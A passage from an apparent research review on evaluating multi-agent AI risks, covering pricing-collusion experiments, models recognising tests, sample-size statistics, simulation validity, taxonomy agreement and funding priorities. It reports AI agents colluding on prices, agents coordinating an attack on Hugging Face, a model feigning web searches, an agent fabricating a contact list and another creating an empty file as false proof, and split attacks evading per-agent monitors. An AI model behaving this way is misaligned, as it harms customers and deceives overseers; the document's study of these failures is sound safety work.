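The wording test is hard because no prompt is completely neutral. In the pricing experiments by Fish and colleagues, neither of two prompts mentioned collusion, but one pointed out that lower prices can increase sales. Agents with the other prompt charged much more, sometimes more than a monopolist would. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, those agents already understood that lower prices sell more, so the difference probably came from what the prompt drew their attention to. Since either prompt could pass for neutral, researchers could collect prompts that shopkeepers actually write and test a random sample of them instead of choosing one.

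Changing the model can matter even more. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran a pricing game with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four developers. Sellers in markets with only Claude agents earned 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, compared with 72% in Gemini markets and 24% in DeepSeek markets. Sellers in GPT markets earned none of it, because their prices drifted so high that customers left. A researcher who had tested only Claude would have wrongly expected stable, profitable collusion from the GPT agents.

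Lee then mixed the models. On average, mixed markets were about as collusive as markets with a single model. Adding Gemini, which started with the highest prices, tended to increase collusion, while adding Claude, which followed its rivals' prices down, tended to reduce it. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to stop any market from settling. So a developer can't predict how a mixed market will behave just by averaging how each model behaves among its own copies. Lee used small models set to minimal reasoning, so the ranking may be different for frontier agents.

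### Do the agents think it is a test?

An agent can recognise a test from its surroundings, such as a tool that returns implausible results, or from the task itself. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated these two clues in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They built a simulation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by copying its tools and the pattern of its requests. They showed models pairs of transcripts, one from the UK AI Security Institute's own use of Claude Code and one from the simulation, and asked which was more likely to be a test. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time and most did worse than chance. When the simulated tasks offered a chance to sabotage safety research, every model judged the simulated transcripts more test-like than the real ones.

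More realistic tools can't solve the second problem. But a deployed agent might find the same task just as suspicious. If so, its behaviour in the test would still be a fair guide to how it would act in deployment.

Agents can recognise a test without mentioning it, so searching transcripts for such remarks isn't enough. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison by the UK institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. It raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. A tester who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often. Researchers should therefore ask agents directly. They should also vary what they tell agents about the setting and see whether the behaviour changes, as the UK institute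 did when it replayed its own incident.

Agents in real use can mistake it for a test. Anthropic found that, in its cybersecurity incidents, Claude tended to ignore or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. If deployed agents often think they are in a test, laboratory agents that suspect they are being tested may predict their behaviour quite well. Researchers therefore need to compare how agents behave in the laboratory and in real use.

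At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work by whether they came from a test. It flagged at least 98.9% of the transcripts from traditional tests and 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations, where users were often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Identifying a test from its transcript doesn't prove that the model detected it at the time.

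### How much evidence is there in 1,200 agents?

Removing contact between agents shows how much of an outcome comes from their interaction. It also makes the evidence easier to count, because agents that can't influence one another provide independent runs.

Suppose 120 purchasing agents each work alone and none of them hides spending. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that all 120 runs pass is (1 − *p*)^120. That chance is about 30% for a failure rate of 1% and about 5% for a rate of 2.5%, so at 95% confidence, 120 clean runs rule out only rates above about 2.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives the same answer. A company that gave these agents 10,000 tasks a day could still have about 250 failures daily. To rule out rates above one in a thousand, it would need about 3,000 clean runs.

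Agents in contact provide less evidence than their number suggests. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise estimate:

effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of agents and *r* is the correlation between any two agents' outcomes. A correlation of 0 means that one agent's outcome tells us nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always do the same thing. In the Hugging Face incident, Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents on the message board. If the correlation was 0.5, the effective sample size was:

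1,200 ÷ (1 + 1,199 × 0.5) = 1,200 ÷ 600.5 ≈ 2

Nobody has measured the real correlation, but even a value of 0.01 would make the 1,200 agents equivalent to about 92 independent observations. Adding more agents wouldn't help much, since at a correlation of 0.5 a million agents would still be equivalent to about two independent observations.

Splitting the agents into several separate groups is much better. Ten groups of 120 agents, with the same correlation inside each group and no contact between groups, would provide about 20 independent observations. For a claim about how groups behave, researchers should count each group as one observation. They would need 120 groups with no failures to rule out a failure rate above 2.5% per group.

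Even without any contact between agents, a thousand runs of one model still tell us about only one model.

### Adding realism

Gradient Institute recommends four stages of testing: simple scenarios, an isolated copy of the working environment, a small pilot and full deployment with monitoring. Testers should compare the results of each stage with those of the one before, and investigate any differences before they go on. A pilot can be falsely reassuring, because people usually supervise it more closely than they will the finished system.

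Within each stage, it helps to change one thing at a time. If researchers add an auditor, change nothing else, and see hidden spending fall from 20% to 2%, they have learned that the auditor matters.

A more detailed simulation isn't necessarily more accurate. Gradient Institute warns that a complex simulation can look more like real systems in general while becoming harder to calibrate to any particular one. For example, a simulated purchasing department might include late deliveries, but the researchers have to decide how often they happen, and a wrong guess could make the forecast worse. Taillandier and colleagues warn of a related problem they call "physics washing", in which a carefully built environment can make a simulation seem trustworthy although nobody has checked whether its agents behave realistically.

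Gradient Institute proposes multiplying the failure rate from an imperfect simulation by a safety factor. If agents fail in 2% of simulated runs and the testers choose a factor of 5, they should plan for a failure rate of 10%. The less they trust the simulation, the larger the factor should be. This is sensible, but it leaves the size of the factor to the testers' judgement. It also gives no protection when a test finds no failures, since five times zero is zero. In that case, the testers could multiply the highest failure rate the test couldn't rule out. After 120 runs without a failure, that rate is 2.5%, so a factor of 5 would give 12.5%.

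*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared language models playing shop customers with real people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated customers made an agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so a single correction factor can't fix the errors. The agent's success rate also changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

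### Predicting before looking

A simulation can match old results because its designers adjusted it until it did. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) shows how to avoid this problem, although it predicts the behavior of people rather than AI agents.

Manning and Horton began with a game in which two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should therefore ask for 19, one who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Manning and Horton gave copies of GPT-4o instructions that described different depths of this reasoning. They then chose the mixture of copies that best matched the choices of fewer than 200 people who had played the game years earlier.

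For the real test, the researchers defined 883,320 possible games by varying the range of numbers, the bonus and the rules, and picked 1,500 at random. They recorded the agents' choices and registered an analysis plan before recruiting 4,500 people, about three per game. After exclusions, 4,249 players and 1,490 games remained.

On average, the agents assigned 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people actually made as GPT-4o did without special instructions. The ratio was 1.38 against a standard prediction from game theory and only 1.22 against treating every choice as equally likely. The method worked better than the alternatives that Manning and Horton tried, but most individual choices were still hard to predict.

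Because the games were a random sample, the result applies to the average of the whole family, including the games nobody played, but not to anything outside the family, such as an auction. The study also shows why a test on new games was necessary. Manning and Horton made agents that always picked a fixed number and found a mixture of them that matched the original data perfectly, but these agents did badly when the rules changed.

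The same method could test forecasts about AI agents, but its success with people doesn't mean it would work for agents. GPT-4o's training data contained far more writing about how people behave than about how future agents will. Human reasoning also changes slowly, whereas a developer can replace a model overnight. Each person in the study made a single choice without any contact with the other player, so the study didn't test the repeated interaction that most multi-agent risks depend on.

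Researchers who study AI agents have one big advantage, which is that they can run the real agent in the laboratory. But they still have to imitate everything around it, including its users, its tools and other companies' agents, and this is difficult.

### Comparing simulations with real use

Williams and colleagues have tested such forecasts against real traffic, though only for single models. They took real conversations with an older model, removed the last answer from each and had a newer model write a replacement. They used the share of replacements that contained a given kind of misbehaviour as their forecast of its rate in the newer model. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates.

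Across three models, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. GPT-5.4's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for the answer. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A tester could use a record like this to choose a safety factor, though a factor of five, which would have covered most of the errors, would not have covered the one for calculator hacking.

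A forecast also needs to be more accurate than a simple guess. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecast with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. The simulation was better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It was more useful where the rate of misbehaviour had changed. It was better for eight of the 11 kinds whose real rate had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5.

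To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 respond again to the users' messages from its own real conversations. Because the model and the messages were the same, any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. The simulation explained most of the largest errors. Without the error it introduced, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Researchers who study groups of agents could likewise re-run a deployed group in their simulation before predicting how a new one will behave.

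Replaying conversations is harder when agents use tools, because the result of a command depends on files and services that may have changed. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the tools in coding work. When that model had access to the original transcript, the old code, past tool results and read-only network services, another model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

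This method has a deeper problem with groups of agents, because when researchers replace one agent's message in a recorded conversation, the other agents can't react to the change. If researchers instead let all the agents continue from that point, the group may soon do things that have no counterpart in the record. The method would also miss most rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

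Customer service offers a simpler comparison. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) covers four deployed versions of an agent that handles card deliveries, with 1,000 real test conversations and 250 simulated ones for each version. Matching the versions matters because differences between simulated and real conversations could otherwise come from changes to the agent. The paper warns that similar conversations don't prove that the company's simulated computer systems behave like the real ones.

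Public logs from large groups of deployed agents also exist. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) analysed 40 days of activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with 1.3 million posts by about 120,000 agents. They contrast it with a 2023 simulation in which agents organised social events and formed relationships. On Moltbook, 91% of the agents that posted never returned to a discussion they had started. Only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) similarly found that no agent had lasting influence and the population didn't reach a consensus.

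In the 2023 simulation, the designers gave the agents goals and memories, while the Moltbook agents followed a checklist every 30 minutes and kept no memory between sessions. The simulation may therefore be a good guide to agents with memories but not to the agents that people actually deployed.

Logs can be wrong too. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that anyone with the right access key could post as any registered agent. An investigator found that several of the most widely shared posts either came from people's marketing accounts or had never existed. Researchers need to know who or what wrote each entry before they treat a log as evidence of what agents do.

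### When results expire

A measured failure rate describes a particular model with particular instructions and tools. On Moltbook, the number of posts per day halved after the platform redesigned the checklist that agents followed. Limits on how often agents could post changed their behaviour immediately, but advice such as "upvote good posts" had no effect until it became a step in the checklist. An estimate of how often the agents post would have been out of date within weeks, even if the underlying models had stayed the same.

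Results go out of date when new models are released, because training changes what agents tend to do as well as what they can do. For example, most of the misconduct in the vending-machine test disappeared in Opus 4.8, and some of it returned in Fable 5. Rates of misbehaviour can also change while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that they often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, though OpenAI was also updating the models' instructions during that time.

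The simplest precaution is to keep the original test and repeat it after every change. A few runs can be enough. If agents used to hide spending in 20% of runs, 20 runs with a new model and no hidden spending would be good evidence that the rate has fallen, because the old rate would produce that result only about 1% of the time. Gradient Institute adds that when a language model grades the results, testers should recheck its grades against those of human graders after any meaningful change to the system or the grader.

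Some findings should last longer. A mathematical proof that agents can accept correction individually but not as a group will remain true, although future agents may not meet its assumptions. Limits set by the environment can also last. Agents with no memory and no access to records can't punish a rival for last week's price cut, however capable they are.

Findings that follow from incentives are also good candidates to hold for deployed agents, especially if they have already held for more than one model. Keppo and colleagues predicted from economic theory that differences in patience or data would weaken collusion, and their main findings held for both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini.

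The size of an effect is much less likely to hold in a new setting than its direction. Keppo and colleagues found that four patient sellers set prices only 11% above the competitive level, while Lee's four Claude sellers made 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. The two markets had different rules, and Lee didn't vary the number of sellers, so extra competitors may still reduce collusion among Claude agents. But a regulator who had concluded from the first result that four sellers were enough to protect customers would have been badly wrong about the second market.

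## Which studies would most strengthen the classification

The classification's categories overlap, a weakness that more experiments can't fix. For example, a reader could file the attack on Hugging Face under at least four categories. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge the overlap for the risk factors.

| Category | Reason to file it there | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart worked together against its wishes | Hammond and colleagues introduce collusion as a problem of competitive settings, and these agents weren't rivals |
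| Network effects | One improvised message board linked isolated agents, and hundreds then joined an attack | Many had impossible tasks and might have cheated without the link |
| Emergent agency | The group reached milestones that a lone agent probably couldn't | The definition speaks of "innocuous" systems that combine, and many of these agents were already trying to cheat |
| Multi-agent security | The agents broke into an outside company | A lone agent might also have started an attack |

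Selection pressures would be a fifth choice, because OpenAI's training had rewarded teamwork.

All five labels can apply to the same attack, so someone counting the categories that have produced a real incident could count one or five from it. The attack is hard to assign to just one of the three failure modes, even though they come from two simple questions about goals and cooperation. Agents also overwrote one another's work during the attack, which looks like miscoordination, so the choice of failure mode depends on whether the reader treats the attack as one event or as hundreds.

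### Would two readers choose the same category?

Researchers can measure this by having several people, called coders, sort the same cases without consulting one another. The usual measure for two coders is Cohen's kappa, which shows how far they agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 100 incidents and decide whether each involves emergent agency. Each says yes to 20 incidents. Both say yes to 10 and both say no to 70, so they agree on 80%. Two coders who each said yes at random 20% of the time would agree on about 68% (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as one common standard for strong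 agreement and notes that many texts recommend 0.80.

People can agree that something went wrong but disagree about what kind of failure it was. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), a study of reasoning errors by single models, raters agreed almost perfectly on which answers were wrong. But when judging whether a wrong answer showed one particular kind of breakdown, one pair of raters agreed on 50.7% of cases, compared with 45.7% expected by chance (kappa = 0.09).

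Better definitions can often help people classify failures more consistently. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) attributes its low first agreement scores, about 0.3 to 0.4, largely to ambiguous borderline cases. In a separate check, agreement between people was 0.61 to 0.79. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people sorted 536 failures of agent teams, and all three chose the same set of categories in 52% of cases. The least reliable category covered repeated or stalled work, so the researchers wrote an explicit rule for it. Cemri and colleagues reached a higher score of 0.88 with their 14 types of team failure, according to *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

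None of these figures applies to Hammond and colleagues' ten categories. To measure agreement on those, five coders who had no part in the classification could each sort 100 cases, including some single-agent failures as decoys. At 20 minutes a case, this would take about 170 hours and almost no computing. If kappa for emergent agency were low, the definition of that category would need rewriting before people debated how common it is.

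Kappa doesn't measure how much the categories overlap, though. Coders might agree perfectly that every case of network effects is also a security problem, and one of the two labels would then add very little. The researchers should also report how often each pair of categories applies to the same case. High agreement doesn't make a category correct either, a point made in the title of *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026). Two coders using the same manual could both wrongly classify the German petrol stations as emergent agency.

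### Sorting by who governs the agents

The Gradient Institute has since proposed a different scheme, written for the Australian government department that houses the country's AI Safety Institute. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, sort deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

- Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent, as when a company's chatbot passes travel requests to the company's booking agent.
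- Federated governance: several organisations' agents interact under agreed rules, as pricing agents do in an online marketplace.
- Open environments: agents meet on the internet with no authority over them all, as when a shopping agent deals with a seller's agent it knows nothing about.

Coders would probably find these tiers easier to apply, because contracts and system diagrams usually show who governs what. The tiers also show who can fix a problem. For example, a company can change how its own agents hand over work, but it can't require every agent on the internet to carry an identity.

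Some cases are still hard to classify. OpenAI governed all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which suggests the first tier, but the harm took place on another company's servers. A deployment can also change tier without its owner noticing. If customers start sending their own agents to a chatbot built for people, the company that runs it no longer governs all the agents involved.

This scheme is best used alongside Hammond and colleagues' categories, because the tier alone doesn't identify what might go wrong. Reid and colleagues themselves list miscoordination, collusion, destabilising dynamics and emergent collective agency within their tiers. Recording both the tier and the category would at least show where the evidence is thin. For example, a collusion result from a company's internal agents provides little evidence about collusion in a marketplace.

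Most evidence from real use will come from the first tier for now. In mid-2026, the businesses that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents to one another deliberately. Many of the federated examples still have people on one side. Pactum's agents, for instance, negotiate with Walmart's human suppliers. Reid and colleagues write that nobody has yet seen agents reshape, at scale, the infrastructure they run on.

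They also name four gaps in the evidence:

- Testing methods: the agents in a system and the links between them change during use, and large tests cost so much that researchers simplify them until they no longer resemble the real system.
- Incident data: public databases mostly record harms that have already become public, and miss the subtler failures that companies find internally.
- Joint tests: no company can put another company's agents in its own test environment, although bad-faith bargaining and tacit collusion arise only between agents with different interests.
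- Monitoring: nobody is in a position to watch a whole population of agents on the open internet.

One of their examples shows the kind of incident that the databases are probably missing. In 2025, four agents in a public experiment called AI Village were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When asked to look it up, a Claude agent created an empty file with a suitable name. The others took the file as proof that the list existed, and the group spent four days searching for it while people kept telling them it wasn't real. Nobody was hurt, and a company that saw this happen internally would have little reason to publish it.

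### What developers and funders cover now

Developers' system cards don't fill these gaps. In August 2026 Anderson found only Vending Bench Arena and the basic Opus 5 tests in them, which measured capability and so provide little evidence of what groups of agents tend to do unprompted. Developers have published more cards since then, which may include more tests. They also do some of this work outside system cards, as Anthropic did with its turf war and game-building experiments, but publishing a separate research paper doesn't commit a company to repeating the test on its next model.

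Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a joint call of up to $10 million with four priorities: realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, infrastructure such as identity and commitment protocols, and oversight of deployed agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* offers grants of up to $300,000, or up to $1 million for larger projects, over one or two years. The full $10 million would fund 10 projects at $1 million each or about 33 at $300,000. The funders planned to notify applicants in autumn 2026.

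For comparison, the UK's Alignment Project, which covers alignment research in general, had over £27 million for about 60 projects in February, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The multi-agent fund is large for a young field, but none of its four priorities mentions shared incident records. We could learn more from those than from another simulation.

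### Five studies in order of value

A study should rank high if either a positive or a negative result would change a category's standing, and if someone could realistically fund it. The costs below are rough guesses.

| Rank | Study | Categories it could change most | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same agents with and without contact, before release | Emergent agency, security and conflict | $15,000 to $400,000 per model |
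| 2 | Shared incident records with transcripts | Security and miscoordination | Little money, but difficult negotiations |
| 3 | First experiments with binding commitments | Commitment and trust | Under $10,000 |
| 4 | Field data from markets where agents trade | Collusion | A large grant and at least a year |
| 5 | Groups that mix model families | Network effects and collusion | A modest addition to the other studies |

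The first study ranks highest because it tests the objection that each agent would have misbehaved alone, which could undermine most of the classification. A developer could report the rates of misbehaviour with and without contact with other agents in every system card, so that readers could see whether the gap was growing.

The main objection is cost. Suppose one agent's run costs $20. Each group counts as only one observation, so the test needs many groups, and 120 groups of 80 agents would cost $192,000. Running the same agents without contact would bring the total to $384,000, which is more than the fund's smaller grants allow. With groups of three, as in the turf war, both conditions together would cost $14,400. Small groups could miss behaviour that needs hundreds of agents, but they are a sensible start, and a developer could reserve the large test for models that do badly in the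 small one.

Incident records come second because experiments can't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. A useful record would include every agent's transcript, the instructions, which agents could reach one another, and how many similar runs ended without trouble. One agent's transcript isn't enough, because an attack can be split among several agents. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues in which monitoring agents one at a time failed to catch such attacks. Full transcripts would also let outsiders sort the same incidents under a different scheme. This matters because a form with a box marked "collusion" makes reporters use the classification that the records should test.

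Companies have good reasons to refuse. Transcripts can contain customers' private data, trade secrets and unfixed security holes, and a company that reports honestly may look worse than one that reports nothing. An independent body could hold the transcripts and let vetted researchers read them on its premises, with customers' names removed. This would be harder for incidents involving different companies' agents, because each company has only its own part of the record. Reid and colleagues suggest shared logs in which each company signs the entries for its own agents, so that it can't quietly change them later.

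Even with good records, studies should first report what kinds of failure occur. They should estimate failure rates only once companies also count the runs without failures.

Experiments with binding commitments could change only one category, but that category has so little direct evidence that a first result would matter a lot. One student could also afford to run them. If a bargaining session between two agents cost $5, a thousand sessions would cost $5,000, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers $7,000 a year for computing and conferences. This study ranks below the incident records because even a clear result would show only what agents do in a laboratory.

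Market data could settle more about a single category than anything else in the table, because it could show how often language-model agents raise prices and how much customers lose. It ranks fourth because it is slow to collect and because we already have the petrol-station evidence on collusion. Giving agents to the shops in randomly chosen towns also raises an ethical objection, since customers there would pay higher prices if the agents colluded. Researchers could set a ceiling on price rises in advance and stop the trial if shops reached it, but they might then not learn how far prices would have risen.

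Mixing model families comes last only because it mostly changes the size of an effect, and researchers can add it to the other studies. It matters most for studies of correlated failures. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each had picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have matched only a third of the time. The agents that searched for the imaginary contact list also came from more than one company. Using several suppliers may therefore protect a business less than it expects, and researchers could measure how much less by testing mixed groups.

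### When the trial itself is dangerous

Open-ended trials can cause the harm they are supposed to study. The attack on Hugging Face and the attempt to plant code in an open-source project both began in tests. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, which reduces the danger because the first stages take place in a closed environment.

A test in a closed environment can't reveal an escape route that its designers have already removed, such as the shared service that OpenAI's agents used to find one another. A developer could keep such services in the test by making working copies of them, with no connection to the real ones or to the internet, and adding an automatic stop that the agents can't reach. This would cost more than an ordinary sandbox, and it would still depend on the developer having noticed every connection to the outside.

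Results can also do harm if they reach the next model's training. Anderson warns that models may learn to collude more subtly if a developer adds a grader that penalises collusion but colluding still earns high rewards. Later models may also learn the methods in published transcripts if they are trained on them. Developers should keep test scores out of the reward signal, and whoever holds the transcripts should keep them off the open web. This would make the work harder for outside researchers to check, which is another reason to give vetted outsiders access to the originals.
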